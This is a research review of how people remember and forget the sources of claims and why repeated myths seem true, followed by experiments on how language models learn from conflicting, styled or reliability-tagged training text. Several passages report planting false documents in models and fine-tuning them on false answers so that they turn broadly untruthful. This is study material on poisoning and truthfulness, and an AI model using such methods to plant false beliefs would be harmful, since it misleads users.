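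Children's ages in these studies suggest that, at least in simple cases, they can judge whom to believe before they can reliably report how they know something. Three-year-olds can favor an informant with a perfect record and take account of what an adult has seen or felt, but they struggle to report the source of their own knowledge. Whitcombe and Robinson's result is the most direct evidence because it tested both abilities in the same children, using the same game.

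Reporting a source may be the harder task, though, because children have to infer that a particular event gave them their knowledge, whereas they can show whom they believe just by choosing an answer. A child might remember the adult speaking and know that the toy is red, yet fail to connect the two. Poor source reports could then reflect a failure to make that inference, even if the child's memory of the event is intact.

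The youngest children may also not be judging informants at all. Schütte and colleagues provide good evidence against the attention account at age five, but they did not test 3-year-olds. In *Development of strategic social information seeking*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2021) argue that simple learned preferences could explain the results of the standard design. In their experiment, 218 children aged 3 to 8 had to work out which of four people could show them how to unlock a box. Performance improved with age and was particularly high among 7- and 8-year-olds. Children may therefore begin to prefer accurate informants years before they can choose a source by reasoning about what that person can show them.

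Children can also remember what someone said without accepting it, which suggests that weighing and remembering are partly separate. In *Young children's treating of utterances as unreliable sources of knowledge*, Robinson, Mitchell and Nye had an adult look inside a misleading box and tell 3- and 4-year-olds what it really contained. Some children didn't believe her, even though they could recall what she had said. Sobel and Finiasz describe a similar finding by Sabbagh and Shafman, in which preschoolers could often report which object an ignorant speaker had called a "blicket" without adopting the word themselves. However, Sabbagh and Shafman tested recall and word learning in different children.

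A child who already knows that an informant is unreliable can discount a claim when hearing it and then safely forget who made it. A child who learns of the unreliability only later needs to remember which claims came from that person. Children who think they have always known something can't trace it to the person who told them. Adults often forget their sources too.

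## How adults remember and forget where they learned something

An adult can know that Canberra is the capital of Australia without remembering where they learned it. Forgetting the source of a true belief usually does no harm, but if the belief is a popular error, the source may have been the best reason to doubt it. Whether people need to remember their sources to resist such errors depends on how well they remember them and on what else they use to decide what to believe.

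### Working out where a memory came from

Source monitoring is the set of mental processes people use to decide where a memory or belief came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out the standard framework in *Source Monitoring* (1993). Their central claim is that a memory typically has no label recording its origin, so people infer the origin from features such as how much visual detail the memory has and whether it includes a time and place.

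Johnson and Mitchell explain the framework in an encyclopedia entry with the same title. Memories of imagined events usually contain less detail about sights and places than memories of real ones, and more about the effort of imagining. Someone who recalls a scene vividly therefore tends to conclude that they saw it. This inference is usually right, but it sometimes fails because some dreams are more vivid than some waking events.

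Most of these judgments are quick. People can also check more slowly, as when someone clearly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party and then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. They take more care when a mistake would have serious consequences. People make more errors when they are distracted, while learning or remembering, and when the possible sources are similar. Two web pages read on the same phone on the same afternoon would presumably be hard to tell apart later.

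People also guess sources from what they expect. In *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*, Schaper and Bayen (2025) showed about 240 people objects in rooms where they belonged, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom, and in rooms where they didn't, such as shampoo in a kitchen. People in such experiments predict that they will remember the expected pairings better, but their memory for the source is either unaffected by expectations or better for the surprising pairings. Explaining this to participants in advance made their predictions less mistaken but didn't fully correct them.

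Believing a claim can determine which source someone remembers for it. Fragale and Heath (2004), in *Evolving Informational Credentials*, found that people who believe a claim tend to attribute it to a credible source, such as the magazine Consumer Reports, rather than to a tabloid such as the National Enquirer. A remembered source is therefore weak evidence for a claim. Someone who believes that knuckle cracking causes arthritis might conclude that they heard it from a doctor, then treat the doctor's authority as a further reason to believe it.

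Some languages require speakers to indicate how they know something. In Turkish, a past-tense verb takes one ending for events the speaker witnessed and another for events they inferred or heard about. Ünal, Pinto and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring sources of event memories*, tested whether regularly marking this difference protects Turkish speakers from source errors. Participants saw evidence that an event had happened, but not the event itself. Both Turkish and English speakers later reported having seen events they had only inferred, especially when seeing the evidence was close to seeing the event itself. The two groups showed equivalent patterns of errors, and the errors persisted when the researchers asked for the specific source of each memory.

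Tosun, Vaid and Geraci (2013) found that Turkish speakers remembered sentences in the witnessed form better than sentences in the non-witnessed form, while English speakers remembered both about equally well. Turkish speakers had no general advantage. Grammar may therefore affect how much attention people pay to secondhand information, but there is little sign that having to state sources makes people better at remembering them.

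### Why repeated claims seem true

People may still find a claim familiar after forgetting where it came from. The illusory truth effect is the finding that people judge repeated statements to be truer than new ones. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. *That's just like, your opinion, man* reports that one of the false statements was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies".

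Twenty of the statements appeared in every session. Their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the unrepeated statements didn't change. The increase was significant for both true and false statements.

Many later experiments found the same effect. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, combined 51 studies. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation, but the gain was smaller when researchers compared a statement's second rating with its first. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. The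 effect was smaller for news headlines, at 0.17.

People believe a claim more the more often they hear it, though each repetition adds less than the one before. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* tested up to 27 repetitions, and the largest gain came from hearing a claim a second time. *The trajectory of truth*, by Henderson, Simons and Barr, tested people immediately and after a day, a week and a month. The effect of repetition shrank with time but was present at all four delays.

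The most common explanation for why repetition makes a statement seem true is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. This can be reasonable. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* points out that people often choose trustworthy friends and newspapers, so a claim they have heard or read before may be more likely to be true than a new one. But the habit fails when someone repeats a false claim on purpose, as in misleading advertising, or when many people repeat the same myth.

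Another explanation is that people mistake an earlier encounter with a claim for confirmation from an independent source. Suppose someone with no initial view hears a claim twice from a person who is right 70% of the time. The claim is still 70% likely to be true. If the listener forgets that both statements came from the same person and treats them as independent, the claim will seem 84% likely.

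People may also fail to give independent sources the extra weight they deserve. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* reports that people who had witnessed an event were misled no more by false details from several sources than by false details repeated by a single source.

### Does knowing better protect people?

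In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made people more likely to answer "true" even when they probably knew the correct answer. Researchers had long assumed that repetition sways people only when they don't know the answer. In one of the 2015 experiments, 39 participants judged 176 statements. Half of the statements were true, half concerned facts the participants probably knew, and half had appeared earlier in the experiment. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* later reanalyzed the data from this experiment.

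Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how people reach these judgments. In one, people search their knowledge first and rely on ease of processing only if they find nothing. In the other, people may accept an easily processed claim without consulting their knowledge at all. The probability of judging a false claim true is then:

Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

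K is the probability of retrieving the relevant knowledge, F is the probability of relying on ease of processing, and G is the probability of guessing "true". If K is 0.8, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability of believing a false claim rises from 11% to 13% in the knowledge-first model and from 19% to 37% in the fluency-first model.

The fluency-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data better, but recent work makes their conclusion less secure. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) changed the knowledge-first model to allow that people may find it easier to confirm a true statement than to refute a false one. With this change, the two models fitted seven existing datasets about equally well.

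The same work also reports a new experiment with 198 people, designed to test the models against each other. Repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the fluency-first model did not. A further experiment gave 126 students a clue before each statement. Helpful clues made them much better at telling true statements from false ones but did not change the effect of repetition.

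In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Schmidt and Heck (2026) tested the models in three experiments that varied the proportion of true statements. Their results support the idea that repetition makes people worse at telling truth from falsehood. But if people's knowledge differs for true and false statements, they couldn't rule out that repetition only makes people more likely to answer "true" when they don't know. The order of the two processes remains unsettled. In either case, knowledge makes people more accurate but doesn't fully protect them from the effect of repetition.

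What people do when they first encounter a claim makes a larger difference. The table gives some of Ye and colleagues' estimates, in standard deviations. A negative number means people judged repeated claims less true than new ones.

| What happened at first exposure | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| People read or heard the claims passively | 0.47 |
| People did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the claims were | 0.42 |
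| People judged whether the claims were true | 0.10 |
| A label marked the claims as doubtful | 0.04 |
| People learned that the source was unreliable | −0.73 |
| People learned at the end of the session that the claims were false | −1.12 |

The last three estimates each rest on 16 or fewer results, so their exact sizes are uncertain. According to a report in The Psychologist, judging truth at first exposure helped people who already knew that Mercury, not Venus, is the planet closest to the sun. It did not help with obscure falsehoods, such as the claim that Garfield was the twenty-first US president. Ye and colleagues add that the benefit seems to disappear after about two days.

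Learning that a source is unreliable can evidently outweigh the effect of hearing a claim repeated. But Ye and colleagues note that this may depend on whether people remember that the source is unreliable when they later judge the claim.

### Familiarity without the source

In *Dissociation of Processes in Belief*, Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) separated the effects of source memory and familiarity on belief. Participants heard statements in male and female voices and learned that the speaker's sex indicated whether a statement was true or false. Participants who later remembered the voice could use it to reject a false statement, but familiarity made the statement more believable whether or not they remembered the voice. They concluded that people recollect sources deliberately, while familiarity affects belief automatically.

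If r is the probability of remembering the source and f is the probability of accepting a familiar claim when the source is forgotten, then

P(accept a claim from the false voice) = (1 − r) × f

Suppose that people accept 50% of new claims and 60% of familiar claims whose source they have forgotten.

| Probability of remembering the source | Claims from the false voice that people accept |
|---|---|
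| 80% | 12% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 10% | 54% |

In this example, the warning still helps when people remember the source only 30% of the time. It backfires when they remember it less than about 17% of the time, because they then believe the claims they were warned about more than claims they have never heard.

Older research measured how persuasion changes over time. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. For example, an article on nuclear submarines was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Immediately after reading, the net shift in opinion was 23% for trusted sources and 7% for distrusted ones. Four weeks later, the figures were 12% and 14%.

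The delayed rise in agreement with distrusted sources became known as the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that the link between a message and its source weakens in memory, so people stop discounting the message even if they can still recall the source. Kelman and Hovland (1953) found that reminding people who had delivered a message restored much of the difference in how much they agreed with trusted and distrusted speakers.

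Later researchers often failed to find a sleeper effect. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined the available studies and found that the effect depends on certain conditions. Persuasion increased more over time when both the arguments and the reason for doubting them had made a strong initial impression, and when people learned the reason for doubt after the message. Readers who already know that a source is unreliable may discount its arguments as they read. This form of learning-time weighting would leave less room for persuasion to increase later.

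### When warnings and corrections fail

People can forget warnings about specific claims in the same way. In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (2005), Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues told younger and older adults that certain health claims were true and others false. Three days later, older adults misremembered as true 28% of the false claims they had been warned about once, and 40% of those they had been warned about three times. Extra warnings still helped younger adults after three days. For older adults, repeating the warnings seems to have made the claims more familiar without making the warnings easier to remember.

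The age difference fits other evidence about source memory. Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1994) discuss the possibility that aging disrupts memory for sources more than memory for facts. Language models can also absorb claims that their training text marks as false, though not necessarily for the same reason.

Skurnik and colleagues' result led some researchers to advise against repeating a myth when correcting it, but later experiments gave this advice little support. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) tested the situation in which a correction is most likely to spread a false claim, when people first hear the claim from the correction itself. Across three experiments with 1,718 participants and a one-week delay, people who read the corrections did not rely on the false claims more than people who had seen neither the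 claims nor the corrections.

Begg and colleagues' distinction helps to reconcile these findings. As people forget a warning, it can become less effective without becoming worse than no warning. It backfires only if people forget the warning almost completely while the claim stays familiar, which may happen more often in older adults or when the warning was easy to overlook.

People may keep using false information in their reasoning after a clear correction, even if they remember the correction. This is called the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had people read about a warehouse fire. Readers were first told that a closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many still referred to the paint and gas when explaining the fire, although they could recall the correction. They did so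 less when the story included evidence of another cause, such as arson.

Without the paint and gas, those readers had no explanation for the fire. They had not simply forgotten the correction. Someone whose fingers ache might likewise keep blaming knuckle cracking until they hear a better explanation.

Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, corrections removed most, but not all, of the influence of misinformation. Corrections worked less well when the misinformation had come from a credible source or when people had heard it several times. They worked better when the source of the misinformation issued the correction.

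### What remembering sources might be for

Source memory looks poorly suited to checking beliefs if people often lose track of their sources and partly infer them from what they believe. In *Why Do We Remember?*, Mahr and Csibra (2018) propose that memory for specific past events serves mainly to support communication. Someone who makes a claim about the past may have to explain how they know, and "I saw it" has a different authority from "someone told me". Listeners can judge a speaker when they hear a claim, so they can keep a well-founded belief without remembering who told them, but they need that memory when somebody else challenges them.

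On this view, an individual can resist popular errors without source memory, but a group may benefit from it. A person who says that the arthritis warning came from their grandmother, rather than that everyone knows it, gives listeners a reason to doubt it. This benefit depends on people reporting their sources honestly and accurately, but Fragale and Heath's findings suggest that people may attribute a claim they believe to a more credible source than the one it came from.

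Even if source memory evolved for persuading others, it could still help people check their own beliefs. The five-year-olds who changed their minds after learning which speaker was reliable used it this way, and Kelman and Hovland's reminders had a similar effect on adults. On Mahr and Csibra's account, then, source memory is less central to resisting error but still useful.

Another view is that people resist misinformation mainly by judging the content of a claim. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people both judge the source and check whether the claim fits what they already believe. Hugo Mercier, a co-author of the paper, gives plausibility checking a central role in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). People tend to reject a claim that conflicts with their beliefs unless they trust the speaker or hear a good argument for it. To check plausibility, they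 need to know something about the subject, but they don't need to remember where they learned it.

The repetition experiments partly support this view. Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable, and implausible falsehoods gained the least from it in the 2025 experiment. Many experiments also use obscure trivia, and participants have little knowledge to check such claims against, so their results may exaggerate how easily repetition changes beliefs that people care about.

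But many popular errors spread partly because they are plausible. A loud crack from a joint sounds like damage, so the arthritis warning easily passes a plausibility check. Mercier accepts that intuitive misconceptions can spread for this reason. Once someone believes such a myth, the same check works against the correction, which now conflicts with their beliefs. Changing their mind then takes a trusted source or a convincing argument.

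In the experiments, source memory helps people reject a familiar claim when they learned of a reason to doubt its source but did not discount the claim at the time. People who rejected the claim when they first heard it, or who know the correct answer, can often resist it without remembering the source. Neither position makes source memory the main reason people resist popular errors.

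## Training on conflicting documents without source labels

Language models learn from documents that disagree about many popular errors. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched openly available training text for twelve disputed medical claims, such as a link between vaccines and autism. They found that a non-negligible share of the documents supported disputed claims, which models could then repeat.

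Experiments with artificial training text show that what a model learns from conflicting claims depends on how often each claim appears, whether the people who are wrong all make the same mistake, and what kind of text the mistake appears in. If only frequency mattered, the model would usually learn the popular error.

### Errors that cancel out

*Transcendence* (2024) argues that a model trained on many people's work implicitly takes a majority vote among them when it gives its most likely answer instead of sampling from all possible answers. In the paper's example, a chess model trained on games by players rated 1000 reached a rating of 1500.

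In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts writing about fictional people and places. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and made their own mistakes about the rest. A model trained on their unlabeled writing got more than 80% of the facts right when it gave its most likely answer. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth while the other 80 were split among different errors. When the model sampled its answers instead, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

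Shared misconceptions don't scatter in this way. A model can still outperform its sources if people write mostly about what they know. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that this requires

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here r is how well an expert answers a given question, g is the expert's share of the text on that question, and E is the average over all questions. The condition requires that, on the whole, the better-informed expert writes more. Knuckle cracking would fail this condition if worried relatives write more about it than doctors do.

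### Random errors and one consistent false rule

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov made correct and wrong solutions equally common. The main training text contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly in the same step-by-step format. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In one version of the text, each wrong solution contained a random error, so this one might end in 2x + 11. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem used the same false rule. If the rule was a(b + c) = ab + c, the wrong answer here would be 2x + 5.

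The main measure is the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong))

The sum covers every wrong solution the error-generating program could have produced, about 12 per problem in the random version. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. Models with 86 million parameters (adjustable weights) scored 59.0% against random errors but only 48.8% against the consistent rule. The second score fell slightly below 50% because the rule's solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the score was 49.3%.

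Researchers usually compare the correct answer with one wrong answer, which exaggerates the preference for truth. Suppose a problem has ten wrong solutions and the model hasn't memorized which one appeared in training. It might give the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The model would have no overall preference for the truth, but the correct solution would still be ten times as likely as any single wrong one. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution only with the random error in the training text, the correct solution's share rose from 59.0% to 77.6%. Measured by average probability per character, the correct solution scored higher in 87.4% of these comparisons. The usual tests therefore overstated the preference three- to fourfold.

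The preference against random errors is modest and depends on the setting. Smaller models did not show it on the main corpus, partly because they gave some probability to solutions that never appeared. In later models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was 54% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against a consistent rule. These models are still very small compared with commercial ones, and they learned only mathematics.

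The result seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. In a further test, the wrong answer depended on one digit in the problem, a pattern the larger models could learn. The correct share fell to about 44%, compared with about 55% when the pattern was too complicated to learn. The fall doesn't prove that the models came to favor the false answer, since they may only have become less sure of the correct one. One exception was a simple rule in which the error always added the same amount to the first multiplication. The correct solution still kept 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no explanation for this and has withdrawn an earlier claim that models favor the truth more strongly when the false rule takes more information to describe.

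A widespread myth resembles the consistent rule because people who believe it make the same error. Most people who are wrong about knuckle cracking say it causes arthritis. If each of them named a different disease, their errors would compete with one another. The comparison is imperfect because a false rule applies to thousands of problems, while a myth may be a single claim that the model has to memorize, though frequent repetition makes a claim easy to memorize. Models also failed to reject consistent errors in ordinary prose. When half the training paragraphs from Wikipedia had every "France" changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", along with similar swaps, models favored the original version of new paragraphs no more often than chance.

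Models follow a consistent error once most of the training solutions contain it. Krestnikov's smallest models favored the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors had less effect. With four different random errors for each correct solution, the correct one still received 36% of the probability at 86 million parameters, well above the 20% expected from frequency alone.

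Direct questions may exaggerate how much false documents affect a model. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matched truthful ones. When asked directly, the models gave the planted answer at least 95.8% of the time. When they had to use the same information to choose a card in a game, they made the planted choice only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often.

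### Why models learn more from newspapers than from novels

Krestnikov's correct and incorrect solutions looked alike, but real documents differ in style, and style carries information about the writer. Li, Cao and colleagues tested whether models use that information in *Formality is Favored* (2024). They invented 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They then wrote conflicting biographies of each person, with one set of facts in one style and a different set in another. Both versions appeared equally often, and each had five wordings.

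The researchers trained LLaMA2-7B, an existing model, on these biographies, then gave it short statements of each version. The preference score is the percentage of cases where the model assigned a higher probability to the version from the first style.

| Styles compared | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspapers and novels | 63.9 |
| Scientific reports and novels | 61.8 |
| Newspapers and social media | 60.7 |
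| Good and poor spelling | 59.5 |
| Scientific reports and social media | 59.1 |
| Newspapers and scientific reports | 50.3 |
| Social media and novels | 50.2 |

The objection to one-on-one comparisons doesn't apply here, because each side had one version of every fact and both versions appeared equally often. But the preference varied a lot by type of fact. Against social media, newspapers scored 77.6 on birth dates but only 52.5 on employers. Wording the test statements like a novel did not raise the novels' scores, so the model wasn't just matching the style of the test statements.

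This is a weak form of learning-time weighting that relies on style instead of a source label. LLaMA2-7B also learned faster from newspapers and scientific reports when nothing contradicted them. In the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size, reaching 77.3 at 6.9 billion parameters. Two Chinese models trained on Chinese biographies scored 57.2 and 60.1 on the same comparison.

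Li and colleagues suspected that models favor a style when its claims match the rest of their training text. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, whose names the model had no reason to trust or distrust. The experiment worked as follows:

1. For some invented people, a newspaper from each group gave a conflicting biography. Extra biographies without a named source then backed one version or the other, for example nine for group A's and one for group B's.
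2. For other people, the training text contained only the two conflicting newspaper biographies.
3. After training, the researchers tested which newspaper's version the model favored for the people in step 2.

When the extra biographies backed both groups equally, the preference score was close to 50. The more the biographies favored one group, the more the model favored that group's claims about the other people, even though nothing else in the text supported those claims. The model had learned which newspapers to favor and applied that preference to new cases.

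The same thing happened when the only difference between the sources was whether the volume number of a fictional paper called *Global News* was above or below 1,000. The preference developed over about ten passes through the data, then leveled off. The model's internal representations of the two groups separated when the source's name came before the biography, but not when it came at the end.

Existing preferences could change in the same way. When extra biographies agreed with newspapers and novels equally often, the model's preference for newspapers disappeared. When they agreed with novels nine times as often as newspapers, the model favored novels.

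### When most of the training text is wrong

None of these biographies was true, so the model could only have been responding to agreement. If most of the training text repeats a myth, an algorithm that scores sources by agreement will raise the credibility scores of sources that repeat it and lower those of sources that correct it, and so rank a source that follows the majority above an expert.

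A model might still learn to favor a medical journal, because the journal agrees with other text about most things, such as which bones are in the hand. The model might then also learn more from the journal's articles on knuckle cracking. Li and colleagues showed that such a preference carries over from one person's biography to another's, but the biographies all covered the same five kinds of facts. They did not test whether a source's agreement with other text about anatomy would lead a model to favor that source on myths.

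They also did not test whether a favored source can outweigh a larger number of ordinary ones, since each person in step 2 had one biography from each side. A model would need a much stronger preference for medical abstracts to side with two of them against a hundred forum posts than against two posts. The study trained existing models on artificial biographies, so it doesn't show how these preferences form during pretraining.

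There is some evidence against the simpler account that models favor outlets their training text describes as reputable. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted how many documents in several large corpora contained both a news outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the models' rankings of the outlets.

### The persona hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues propose that models learn to recognize truthful writers as a group. In their account, pretraining text comes from many writers, and a model predicts it better by inferring what kind of writer wrote each passage. No writer is right about everything, so the model has to connect people who are truthful about different subjects. It can do this only if their writing shares features, such as formality or agreement on certain facts. These features make up a "persona", and the model continues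 a text as someone with that persona would.

In their first test, Joshi and colleagues gave the Alpaca model questions from TruthfulQA. Before the model wrote anything, they used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances two kinds of error) was about 65%, better than guessing. It also beat guessing within five of the six largest question categories, so it wasn't relying only on the topic. The researchers suggest that the model was responding to the question's style or to a false assumption in it. This fits the hypothesis, but the probe could also have been detecting which questions were hard.

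The second test was the fine-tuning experiment, in which true answers to some TruthfulQA questions made Alpaca more truthful on unrelated ones. Several further results support the persona explanation:

- Training on false answers had the opposite effect, cutting truthfulness from 39% to 10%.
- Training on ordinary trivia or search questions did not help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.
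- Truthfulness also rose in whole categories of questions that the researchers had left out of training.
- A fifth of the questions worked as well as four-fifths, which suggests that the model was mostly using something it had already learned.

The effect was much weaker on a separate set of 83 misconceptions. Training on true TruthfulQA answers raised truthfulness there from 54% to 59%, which could be due to chance. Training on false answers reduced it to 31%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can learn to be generally untruthful than that it can learn to be generally truthful.

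The third test used invented arithmetic. Each symbol had a true meaning and a false one. For example, "3 op 2" might equal 5 if the symbol meant addition and 1 if it meant subtraction. Every equation began with a mark identifying its writer. In one corpus, two writers nearly always used the true meanings of all four symbols, and a third nearly always used the false ones. Other writers appeared with only three of the symbols. When the model had to complete equations in which these writers used the fourth symbol, it gave mostly true answers for writers who had been truthful with the other three and mostly false answers for those who had not.

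In the second corpus, each of the three main writers was right about only two symbols, with little overlap. The model gave false answers for the most truthful of the other writers. It had apparently copied the writer with the most similar record, who was wrong about the fourth symbol. The training text contained the true answer for every symbol, but no group of writers connected these answers.

A further probe found both the true and the false answer in the model's internal activity, whichever writer the model was imitating. The model seemed to compute both answers and then select one. If larger models do the same, this would explain why a little fine-tuning has a large effect, since it only has to change which answer the model selects.

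The marks identifying each writer limit what this experiment shows, because they are source labels. With ordinary documents, the model would have to infer the writer from the text itself.

### What would count against the hypothesis

Under the persona hypothesis, a model favors the truth only if truthful writers share features it can recognize. Krestnikov's results partly contradict this, because the 86-million-parameter models favored correct solutions over random errors even though nothing distinguished the writers. Models evidently have another way to filter out scattered mistakes. But when the errors followed a consistent false rule and the writers were still indistinguishable, the models had no preference, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis may therefore matter most for popular myths, which are consistent.

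Shared style does not seem to be necessary either. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* trained a very small model on pairs of statements that were either both true or both random, with no difference in wording. The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 training steps. After about 7,500 steps, it began to separate true statements from false ones and became less confident in the correct second fact when the first was wrong. A full-sized model, LLaMA3-8B, behaved similarly. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones.

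This broadens the hypothesis, because a model can estimate how truthful a passage is by comparing it with facts it has memorized. But in the small model's training text, the "true" answer was just the most frequent one. A model that learned a myth as the usual answer would count repeating the myth as evidence that a writer is truthful, and correcting it as evidence that the writer is unreliable.

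The hypothesis would also be weaker if truthfulness in one subject had little to do with truthfulness in another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical statements. They found some internal signals of truth that worked across all the kinds, some that worked for only a few, and some that were specific to one. A model may therefore represent several partly connected groups of truthful writers rather than one. Joshi and colleagues had seen signs of this, as their probe worked better on economics than on stereotypes. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) still starts from the persona hypothesis to design probes that work across subjects.

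Another test would be to fine-tune a model on misconception questions for which "no" is the right answer only half the time. If the gains on unrelated questions disappeared, the original model had probably learned to say "no" more often rather than to imitate truthful writers.

Even a model that recognizes who is speaking may not use that knowledge reliably. Wen and colleagues gave saved copies of OLMo3-32B about a hundred harmless biographical facts about a historical figure, written as if the person were answering questions. With facts about Hitler, the model named him correctly about 90% of the time from 2 trillion training tokens (pieces of text) onward. But its accuracy on further questions, such as who Hitler's doctor was, varied between 20% and 95% from one saved copy to the next. Likewise, a model could recognize that a careful doctor is speaking and still fail to answer as that doctor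 would.

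## Training on documents labelled reliable, unreliable or false

Li and colleagues' model came to favor some invented newspapers because other training text agreed with them. A developer could give a model similar information directly by labeling documents as reliable, unreliable or false. If the labels worked well, the training text could keep its hundred forum posts about knuckle cracking, each with a note that the claim is a myth, and the model would learn that people make the claim without learning to assert it itself.

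The experiments seem to conflict. In some, a meaningless string of characters placed before a text changed how much a model learned from it. In others, models absorbed claims that were plainly described as false in the training documents.

### Teaching a model which tag to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn to rely on one source more than another. They used Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with an alias, a random string such as "xyz". The experiment then went as follows:

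1. The model trained on definitions, each made up of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". There were two tags, both random strings of six characters, so neither meant anything to the model beforehand.
2. In the same stage, the model trained on separate questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do?" and "Queen". Definitions under one tag always agreed with these answers, and definitions under the other tag never did. For example, a definition under the unreliable tag might say that "abc" was Socrates, while the answers had abc living in the United Kingdom.
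3. In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases under both tags, this time without any questions or answers.
4. The researchers asked about the new aliases and counted how often the model answered as if the definitions were true.

The model did so more often for definitions under the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well. Something it learned in the first stage had evidently changed how it learned in the second. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. "Meta-learning" means learning how to learn, and it was "implicit" because ordinary training produced it, without an algorithm designed for the purpose.

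This is a form of learning-time weighting. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Krasheninnikov compares the two tags to Wikipedia and the forum 4chan. A person who has found Wikipedia more reliable will take in a new claim from it more readily, even before checking the claim.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences between the tags as "small but significant", and they appeared consistently across 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases. The differences were larger when the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, though it answered fewer of these questions correctly overall.

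In the first stage, the model still absorbed some of the false definitions tagged unreliable, even though they made the training answers harder to predict. It did slightly worse on further questions about aliases with these definitions than on questions about aliases with no definition.

### What the effect depends on

Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this because a model needs background knowledge to tell the tags apart. For example, the definition of "abc" conflicts with the answers, but a model can detect this only if it has learned that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. The effect also appeared in LLaMA2-7B and the larger GPT-Neo models.

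The reliable tag had an advantage even without pretraining on ordinary text. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on a puzzle in which each alias stood for a number and the questions asked whether that number was in a list. The advantage was weak but statistically clear. When the model saw more questions about each alias, it answered almost perfectly and the definitions stopped making a difference, because it could work out the number from the questions alone.

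In another experiment, the researchers varied how often each tag correctly indicated whether a definition agreed with the answers. When the tags were right only half the time, the model treated them the same. As the tags became more consistent, the difference in how it treated them grew. When they were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions under the reliable tag more than true definitions under the unreliable one, so the tag influenced it more than the answers it had seen about the same alias.

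A source with an excellent record could therefore pass on an isolated myth, as could the mostly accurate sources in Dong and colleagues' simulations. The experiment also defines reliability as agreement with the questions and answers, and those answers could be false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could mislead a model in this way.

The second stage also included definitions under a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on these definitions than on those under the reliable tag. This is hard to explain if the model had learned to trust the reliable tag, because a source with no record should not be more persuasive than one with a perfect record.

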